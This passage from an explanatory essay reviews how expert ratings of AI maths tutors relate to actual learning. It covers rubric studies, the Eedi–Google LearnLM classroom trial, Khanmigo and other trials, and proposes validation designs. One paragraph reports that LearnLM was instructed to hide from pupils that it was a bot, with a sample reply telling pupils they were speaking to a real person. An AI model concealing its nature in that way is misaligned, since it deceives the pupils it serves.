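| Partial or short-term success | 27.9% | 41.8% |
| Long-term success | 84.4% | 68.1% |

The best expert approved of most interventions, and most had gone well. There seem to have been only about a dozen failures, and only the harshest possible rating counted as predicting one, so the zero in the table shouldn't be given much weight. The trainees who chose the interventions also reported the outcomes, and some may have judged their own results generously. Still, a developer wants ratings mainly to catch replies that won't work. On average, the five experts recognised only 32% of the failures and 29% of the short-term successes, compared with 72% of the long-term successes.

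### Asking the learners instead

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, a physics experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, shows why learners' opinions can't simply replace experts'. Students learned more from active classes but felt that they had learned less. The researchers assigned them at random and gave both groups the same content and handouts. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* reports that some students complained in interviews that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. A pupil could easily misjudge the two replies to the bracket mistake in the same way, since the full solution makes sense as she reads it and the question makes her feel stuck.

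Some learners can tell when they have learned more. In a later randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who have already finished a degree may be better at judging their own learning. If so, a twelve-year-old is probably a less reliable judge than Deslauriers's students were.

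Experts and learners can also both be wrong. Inglis describes e-Proofs, a resource that the mathematician Lara Alcock designed to guide university students through a proof line by line, with audio and graphics. Students gave it an average of 25.5 out of 32 on a feedback form. Colleagues who observed it in use also liked it, and Loughborough University won an £80,000 grant to develop more e-Proofs after expert reviewers assessed the project.

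Somali Roy, a doctoral student, then had 49 undergraduates study a proof for 15 minutes, either as an e-Proof or as plain text, and tested them immediately and again two weeks later. Those who had used the e-Proof remembered less. Inglis attributes this to e-Proofs supplying explanations that students benefit from constructing themselves. The experiment was small, but Inglis describes the overall evidence as robust.

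A tutor that smoothly explains every step of 2(x + 3) = 14 might likewise earn the approval of the pupil, her teacher and a panel of experts, yet leave the pupil less able to solve the next equation than a page from a textbook would have.

Inglis cites a 2017 meta-analysis of university teaching that found no significant correlation between students' ratings of their teachers and how much they learned. But school pupils' survey answers did help to identify effective teachers in the Measures of Effective Teaching project, so whether students' feedback predicts learning depends on what researchers ask.

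Asking both teachers and students to judge feedback at least shows whether they agree. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* found that teachers gave AI comments on English learners' essays average ratings between 4 and 5, and that students clicked "like" more often than "dislike". But the comments that teachers rated highly did not overlap significantly with those that students liked. The study had no tests from before and after the course, so it couldn't show whose approval better predicted learning.

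### What a high-scoring reply shows

By 2025, some language models scored nearly as well as human tutors on rubrics. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 maths conversations. Seven models and a human tutor labelled "expert" replied to every mistake, and a novice tutor replied to 76 of them. Each reply could earn up to two points on each of the BEA competition's four criteria, based on the competition's labels. The larger models came close to the expert on average, while the small model Phi-3 scored about as badly as the novice.

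The models' replies, however, were longer, more polite and harder to read than the experts', with a more varied vocabulary, and they pressed students less to check their answers or explain their reasoning. Among replies to the same mistake, those that pressed for accuracy tended to score higher and the more polite ones slightly lower, while length made no detectable difference. The finding about accuracy is shaky because the researchers detected this pressing with a program that was only somewhat better than chance. When they checked the replies it rated highest and lowest against their own labels, it got 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

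Many of the "expert" tutors may also not be experienced teachers. Only 76 conversations include a novice's reply, which suggests that the other 220 came from MathDial, whose tutors Scarlatos and colleagues call crowd workers. A model that matches these tutors doesn't necessarily match an experienced teacher.

These ratings show whether a reply has the features that the rubric's designers were looking for, which is useful for rejecting a tutor that overlooks mistakes. But the score is fixed before any pupil reads the reply. A reply such as "Look at the bracket again. What does the 2 in front of it multiply?" would probably get all eight points, whether the pupil then answered "the x and the 3" or just "the x". Once a model and a good teacher both score near the maximum, the rubric can't show which teaches more. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun acknowledge that their analysis doesn't capture learning.

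### How to validate a rubric

To find out whether a rubric measures anything that helps pupils, researchers can compare its scores with later results:

1. Test the pupils, then randomly assign them to tutors.
2. Have raters score each session on every criterion, without seeing any test results.
3. Some weeks later, give the pupils new problems to solve without help.
4. Estimate which criteria predict the later results.
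5. Repeat the comparison with new pupils and sessions.

The fourth step could use an equation such as

later score = a + b × earlier score + c₁ × criterion 1 + c₂ × criterion 2 + …

If the first criterion is "guides with questions" and c₁ is 3, an extra point on that criterion is associated with three more marks later, among pupils who started at the same level and whose sessions scored the same on every other criterion. If c₁ is close to zero, the developer can still keep the criterion for another reason, such as kindness, but shouldn't present it as a measure of learning.

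The result can mislead if tutors treat weak and strong pupils differently. Suppose that, without extra hints, 100 weak pupils would each score 40 on the later test and 100 strong pupils would each score 80. Extra hints raise any pupil's score by 5 marks, but the tutor gives them to 80 of the weak pupils and only 20 of the strong ones. The pupils who got hints average 53 and the others average 72, so the hints appear to lower scores by 19 marks. Including the earlier score in the equation removes most of this problem, but it doesn't account for differences that the first test missed, such as how tired a pupil was. A safer way to test a criterion is to vary it deliberately, for example by telling the tutor to give extra hints to a random half of the pupils.

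Researchers need about 200 sessions, a manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. They need more if they test many criteria. With 25 criteria, about one will look significant by chance even if none predicts learning, which is why the fifth step is important.

Gargani and Strong (2014) built a rubric for scoring human teachers in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?* They began with 11 items, dropped two that raters rarely saw in lessons, and then removed or rewrote others according to how well they predicted pupils' progress. The six remaining items covered the lesson's objective and delivery, questioning, clarity, time on task and pupils' understanding. After about four hours of training, raters scored the first 20 minutes of a lesson.

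The researchers had refined these items on videos of eight teachers, so raters' 75% accuracy in sorting the same eight was weak evidence. The better test used 27 mostly new teachers from the same district. One group of raters correctly sorted 78% of them as above or below average, and another group sorted 70% correctly, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When the researchers combined both groups' scores, the correlation with pupils' progress that year was 0.37, just short of statistical significance. That is higher than the 0.09 to 0.27 they quote for much longer rubrics in the Measures of Effective Teaching project, but with a sample of only 27, chance could have strongly affected the result. The researchers claim only that their six items predict one result of good teaching, not that the items define it.

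Whether expert approval predicts learning also depends on which result is measured. Wiliam describes a study of 10,534 students taking calculus in the American military. Students with less experienced instructors did better in the exam at the end of the course but worse in the courses that followed. A rubric validated against that exam would have favoured the wrong instructors if the goal was success in later courses.

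### Has anyone done this for AI tutors?

Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure for an AI tutor, but a few studies have done parts of it. Lee and colleagues compared one criterion, how much help the model gave, with students' scores on three later exams taken without AI. They found no statistically significant link after controlling for students' earlier results and the kinds of messages they sent, but the test was weak because so few replies held back help.

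*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compares rubric scores for feedback on programming with what students did next. A language model judged whether each piece of feedback had influenced the student's next version of the code and whether the student had applied it correctly. These measures are closer to learning than a rating of the feedback alone. But a student can apply a fix correctly and still make the same mistake in the next program. Adak and colleagues warn against treating success on the current task as equivalent to success on a delayed test.

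Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *StudentBench*. They gave 2,383 people, mostly students, an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and tested them before and after on new questions for the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, a gain statistically equivalent to that from human tutoring. Separately, they had 51 expert tutors make 2,028 comparisons of the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and used fixed rules to check the transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as leaving room for the student to try first.

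The experts tended to prefer Anthropic's models. Among students who started in the top quarter in maths, however, four of the five largest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. This may be a sign that experts don't always prefer the tutors that students learn most from, but the researchers call the result exploratory, and it concerns only the strongest students. In the study's headline results, they rank the tutors separately on each measure and don't test whether experts' preferences predict gains. With only a dozen or so AI tutors, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

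One of its findings is that, in maths, faster replies from the AI were associated with more messages from the student, which were associated with more correct practice and, in turn, larger gains. This doesn't prove that speed helps, because keener or more able students may practise more anyway. But experts reading a transcript would probably miss the delays, so they could rate every sentence of a slow tutor highly even if the student had spent much of the hour waiting.

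Comparing expert scores with learning gains in individual sessions would be a much stronger test than ranking tutors, since there are 1,971 AI transcripts. Northcutt and colleagues have published their de-identified data, so other researchers could ask experienced tutors to score a sample of the transcripts and compare the scores with each student's gain. If reading a transcript takes 20 minutes, having three experts score each of 400 transcripts would cost $32,000 at the $80 an hour that the *PATS* teachers earned. The students took the second test straight after the tutoring, so this comparison wouldn't show whether experts can recognise teaching that has lasting effects.

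## Do these models meet the needs of real classrooms?

Few trials with school pupils have tested a model trained on teachers' judgements. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the best documented one, run by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a company whose maths platform is used by hundreds of British secondary schools.

### The Google and Eedi trial

The trial lasted seven weeks in May and June 2025 and involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The pupils already used Eedi for an hour a week in maths lessons. Every question on the platform has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer matches a known misconception. If a pupil picks 2x + 3 as the expansion of 2(x + 3), for example, the platform can usually identify the misconception from that choice.

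The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 to get a text chat with a tutor. At the start of each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would work alone or supervise a version of LearnLM that Google had fine-tuned from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. When supervising, they read each of LearnLM's drafts and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

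The table gives pupils' success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier results:

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | Any further attempt on the topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

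The last column attracted the most attention. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic after a LearnLM chat than after a chat with a human tutor alone, and came close to the 69.0% scored by pupils who had needed no help on the previous topic. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM chats were better at 93.6%, which is encouraging, but there may be no difference. A trial would need about 1,200 chats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.5 points at the usual significance level. This comparison used 328 chats with LearnLM and 376 with a human tutor alone.

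It also covers only chats after which the pupil started the next topic on the same day. By the paper's counts, that was about 70% of the LearnLM chats and 75% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if LearnLM's questions took longer and slower pupils ran out of lesson time, the remaining LearnLM pupils would be slightly stronger. The adjustment for earlier results should remove some of this bias. A multiple-choice question later the same day is also a weak test of lasting learning.

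The advantage over hints is also less certain than it looks. Pupils who cancelled a chat before the tutor's first message got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. Pupils impatient enough to cancel might also have rushed the next question.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Eedi's tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged and altered one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove an emoji. Together these make up the 76.4% that the researchers report as approved with no or minimal edits. The teachers on Tutoria left almost the same share of drafts unchanged. Eedi's tutors had stricter instructions, though. They were told to revise each message until they would be satisfied sending it themselves, so their approval probably means more.

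A review after the trial found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But the reviewers seem to have searched only the 926 drafts that tutors changed. They would have missed any error that a tutor overlooked, so the true rate could be higher.

The edits are better evidence of what pupils need. The researchers attributed 44.3% of them to pacing, or about 410 messages, which is one in nine of LearnLM's drafts. Often the pupil had already found the answer, but LearnLM's draft continued the discussion. One tutor imitated how pupils responded: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

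In one case, the pupil had chosen the right option, and LearnLM drafted a question to have the pupil explain the answer in their own words. The tutor, a qualified teacher, deleted the question and explained that "we have to multiply the whole expression of p − 3 by 4", which is the rule that the pupil with the bracket mistake forgot.

PEARL's developers found that reinforcement learning can produce tutors that ask too many questions, but Eedi's instructions may also have contributed here. When a pupil had the right answer, the instructions let LearnLM either offer to return the pupil to the lesson or "dig deeper" in case the answer was a guess. A tutor who knows the class can often tell which pupils are guessing.

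Another 19.5% of the edits changed the persona or tone. Tutors turned "Okay" into "Great" and removed emojis, which one tutor said came across as "a bit fake". Another tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, but LearnLM's instructions included no record of earlier chats. Most of the remaining edits made a message clearer or more accurate. For example, when a pupil was reading a graph, a tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant with one about how many students were in the class.

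The habit that tutors corrected most often in LearnLM may also have been the one that helped pupils. In a later post, Eedi staff describe a working hypothesis from Bibi Groot, who co-led the study, that the human tutors tended to identify the misconception and fix it quickly, while LearnLM made pupils reflect on their own reasoning. One tutor said the AI gave the "feedback I would like to give if I had more time". If Groot is right, some of the pacing edits kept pupils in the chat but reduced how much they learned. The trial can't show whether this happened, because the tutors chose which messages to cut short. Researchers could test it by letting tutors change the pacing in a random half of the chats.

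### What the trial leaves mixed together

LearnLM's advantage, if it is real, could come from its training on teaching, Eedi's detailed instructions, the information about each misconception, or the teacher who checked every message. No group chatted with an ordinary version of Gemini that had the same instructions and supervision, so the trial can't show what expert feedback added.

A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objected that pupils in the supervised chats were getting two tutors instead of one. That is fair, so the headline comparison means that teachers with LearnLM's drafts did at least as well as teachers without them. *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary, goes too far in concluding that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", because a tutor approved every message before pupils received it.

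The pupils also couldn't tell when LearnLM was writing, because both kinds of chat looked the same and the model had instructions to hide that it was a bot. One sample reply for rude pupils included a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. Pupils had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, and a real person did oversee each message. But Google's team warned after its 2025 arena that pupils may give up on the questions much sooner if they know that nobody is there.

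The schools were fairly varied in exam results and family income, but only 2% to 11% of their pupils spoke English as an additional language, below the national average. The results therefore provide little evidence about pupils who might struggle to read the tutor's messages.

### Eedi's next two trials

Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the public registration of the follow-up, sets out four groups. After a wrong answer, pupils get one of these:

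- recorded explanations and practice questions
- an AI tutor that knows the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with the pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum as well
- a human tutor working alone

Human tutors again review every AI message. Pupils stay in one group throughout, so the researchers can measure effects that build up over a term. The main outcome is the pupil's score on STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. This is a much better measure than performance on the next question on Eedi's own platform. The registration doesn't name the AI model, although Google DeepMind is again a partner.

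The new trial shares a weakness with the first. Three of the five tutors interviewed in 2025 said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts, and in the new trial tutors switch between groups from day to day. If they use what they learn from the AI when working alone, the human group will improve and the measured difference will shrink.

Eedi Labs planned for 1,200 pupils, and Eedi's *Launched* reports that 1,525 took part, in ten schools. It promised results for summer 2026, but they had apparently not appeared by early December. The two AI groups differ only in the information the tutor has about the pupil, so the results should show whether that information makes an AI tutor better, but not whether training on teachers' feedback does.

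J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a third trial, under way for the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes. According to the trial's registration, which has the same title, an AI tutor opens a chat after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks. This is closer to what a school could afford, since a person apparently won't approve every message.

### Tutors with an AI assistant

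Tutor CoPilot, which Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested in 2024, keeps the human tutor in charge. The tutor talks to the pupil and can ask the AI for suggestions. KION, a Californian broadcaster, points out that this reverses Eedi's arrangement, in which the AI drafted and the human corrected. Tutor CoPilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions, rather than training, based on how expert tutors reason about mistakes.

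About 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils took part. Scaffold's *AI Tutoring and the Efficacy Question* reports that pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had access to the assistant. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the difference was nine points. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor per year.

The larger gain for weak tutors makes sense if the assistant passed on something that good tutors already knew. But the control group had no AI assistant, and GPT-4 might have helped just as much without the experts' guidance. The lists of tutoring steps that GPT-4o wrote for Cho and colleagues suggest that this is plausible.

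### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Many pupils who are given an AI tutor to use directly hardly use it. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. Khan Academy had set Khanmigo up to coach pupils without giving answers. Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small effect similar to what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without the tutor. Eedi's second trial would probably miss an effect of this size, since its designers estimated only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two AI groups.

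The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on a third of the days they practised. Even in sessions where pupils made a mistake, they asked for its help only 17% of the time. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Barshay (2026) sums up the problem in her title, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. Eedi avoided this problem by opening a chat automatically after a wrong answer, while a qualified teacher watched for signs that the pupil was losing patience.

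### Opposite results in school and college

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, November 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. One followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths practice site whose AI tutor can chat, draw on a whiteboard and speak eight languages. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all.

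The other study tested an AI assistant that the University of Maryland developed. Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. Their students became less engaged and got lower grades.

The Arizona study is weaker than the Maryland one, and together they are only weak evidence that AI tutors suit children better than undergraduates. Nobody assigned the Arizona pupils to use Goblins more or less, so the keen ones may simply have done more maths and scored better. The Maryland professors were assigned at random, but with 15 in each group, a few unusual classes could have a large effect on the results. Their courses also ranged from English to biology, and a tool can fail in an essay course for reasons unrelated to students' age.

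Teachers had more influence over the AI tutor Goblins than over most others, though they may not have trained its model. They chose the problems, or could upload their own, and decided which pupils should do them. Pupils talked to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, which is good by the standards of educational software, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

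### Two studies from Cambridge

*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) reports that AI maths teaching is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback, and that the researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" at a time when England plans to give them to disadvantaged pupils. This doesn't necessarily contradict Eedi's result, because Eedi tested a human with an AI against a human without one, not an AI against a human tutor. How far the Cambridge finding applies to models trained on teachers' feedback depends on which tools the researchers tested and what instructions those tools had.

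A separate experiment by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of Cambridge's education faculty compared Khan Academy's AI tutor with human tutors and with web search. In *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (University of Cambridge, 2025), Ennion explains that she wanted to know how tutors affect effort and perseverance as well as answers. About 150 students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on hard maths questions in two 20-minute rounds. The AI and human tutors both gave hints and withheld the answers.

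The students with human tutors solved the most questions. Afterwards, 5.8% of them felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those using web search, according to Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua report. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than students with human tutors did. The extra effort might lead to more learning later, or it might mean that the AI left them struggling with something a human tutor would have noticed. Downes (2026) suggests in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the paper, that human tutors may simply be better at motivating and challenging students. The students had help solving the questions, so their scores don't show what they could do alone a month later.

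These trials differ in almost everything that would matter for judging expert feedback:

| Trial | What shaped the AI's teaching | Who stood between the AI and the learner | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, 2025 | Google's training on teaching, plus Eedi's instructions | A teacher, who approved every message | Next questions on the platform |
| Tutor CoPilot | Instructions based on expert tutors' reasoning | A tutor, who could ignore the suggestions | Mastery of each topic |
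| Khanmigo in Tennessee | Khan Academy's settings for coaching | Nobody | Standardised maths scores |
| Goblins | Its developers, with problems chosen by teachers | Nobody during the chat | Year-end maths test |
| Maryland | The university's developers | Nobody during the chat | Engagement and grades |
| Ennion and McLellan | Khan Academy's instructions to give hints | Nobody during the chat | Questions solved, effort and stress |

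### Stanford's overview

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues searched more than 800 papers on behalf of Stanford's SCALE Initiative and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which tested a tool with pupils in American schools. The November update (SCALE Initiative, 2026) counts 52 papers with strong causal evidence, including five new studies of pupils in American schools.

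Fesler and colleagues found that pupils generally do better while they can use the AI, but that results are mixed once they work without it. Tools with pedagogical guardrails, such as a tutor that reasons step by step instead of giving the answer, look more promising than general chatbots. This supports building some view of teaching into the tool. It is weaker evidence for training the model on expert feedback, because a guardrail can be a single sentence in the system instruction.

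Schools are already making decisions about AI without waiting for better evidence. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, while Los Angeles and New York have restricted generative AI in class. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the Goblins study, also commissioned independent evaluations of other tools in the 2025–26 school year. It has promised to publish a summary of every evaluation, including the disappointing ones, which should make its results easier to trust than successes a company selects from its own results.

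### What teachers need and trials seldom measure

Teachers want a tool that fits what they are teaching. The 30 teachers in Xiao and colleagues' study had to rework test questions that were at the wrong level, and tutors who used Tutor CoPilot complained that some suggestions didn't suit the pupil's grade. In Eedi's trial, the platform gave the model the question, the correct answer and the misconception. A teacher using an ordinary chatbot has to supply all of that. The trials don't report how often a tutor used a method the class hadn't covered yet.

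But fitting the curriculum isn't enough. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial with 193 teachers in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Half of them got a ChatGPT-based assistant customised to the national curriculum, which they used mainly to write notes, assignments and exams. Over ten weeks, their pupils found lessons slightly less interesting and enjoyable than the other teachers' pupils did. Average exam results didn't change, but results fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results. The researchers suspect that these teachers used the AI's material without adapting it.

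That result complicates the case for using AI to save time, one of the main benefits teachers hope for. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them about six hours a week. Fesler and colleagues also found that teachers spent less time planning with AI without producing worse lessons. But a lesson plan can be as good as before on paper and still bore a class if it no longer sounds like the teacher. Researchers who measure hours saved should therefore also ask pupils whether the lessons hold their interest.

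Managing a whole class is a different problem from tutoring one pupil. When Eedi asked its tutors for LearnLM's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 chose help with supporting several students at once. The researchers couldn't measure this benefit properly because tutors switched between the two kinds of chat during the same lesson, and the researchers only simulated it informally afterwards. The tutors were extra adults working remotely, and the researchers don't report whether the teacher in the room had more time for pupils or had to deal with complaints about the chat.

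Pupils who won't take part are the hardest to serve. A mother quoted in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* recalls that her son looked at the screen as if to say, "This isn't happening." *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes a set of trials in which 355 children in the first five grades were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for half an hour twice a week. Some also had a human tutor to encourage them, but both groups used the AI tutor far less than planned.

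SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* notes that seeing the same tutor regularly improves pupils' attendance, motivation and learning. Ratings of replies can't measure these effects, but a developer could at least record how many pupils open the chat, how many come back and which ones don't, and report those figures next to the teaching scores.

### A trial that would isolate expert feedback

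In the closest existing experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students either a plain GPT-4 chatbot or one instructed to use teacher-designed hints and not give the answer. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, then 17% worse in an exam taken without it. The version with hints largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI. Its instructions also included the correct solutions, so part of the difference between the chatbots may come from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. Eedi cites the study as a reason for limiting what its own tutor can do.

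To isolate expert feedback in training, researchers would start with one model and make three versions:

1. The original model, with no further training on teaching.
2. The model trained on the preferences of adults who have never taught.
3. The model trained on teachers' preferences about the same pairs of replies.

All three versions would get the same system instruction, curriculum information and interface. Comparing the first and third would show what the whole training process adds. Comparing the second and third would show whether it matters that the raters were teachers, because their training would otherwise be the same.

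The researchers should randomly assign each pupil, rather than each chat, to one of the three versions of the tutor for a term. Human supervisors would block unsafe messages but make no other changes, because correcting every draft would make the versions more alike. They could still record the edits they would have made. Several weeks after the last session, all the pupils would solve new problems without help. The analysis would include pupils who ignored the tutor, because a version that few pupils want to use is a worse tutor in practice.

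If an earlier test explains half of the variation in scores, the trial needs about 780 pupils per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05, which is more realistic for a change in training alone, would take about 3,100 per version. A trial that large would be expensive but has precedent, since Eedi's third trial has 5,900 pupils.

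Companies with many users could first look for promising differences by swapping in a model trained on teachers' feedback and testing it the way Khan Academy tests changes to Khanmigo. Khan Academy makes one change at a time and checks whether pupils get the next problem right. Adding a summary of the pupil's recent work improved results on the next problem by 3.4% across 608,000 conversations. However, this test comes too soon to show lasting learning. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study of fractions in which pupils with AI help gained mainly on the easiest questions, which were most like their practice.

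A version of the model without the teaching data may be hard to find, because Google now mixes that data into Gemini itself. The Eedi paper advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of LearnLM. Only Google could supply an otherwise identical Gemini for comparison. Everyone else would have to start from a model with public weights and collect the teachers' judgements themselves.
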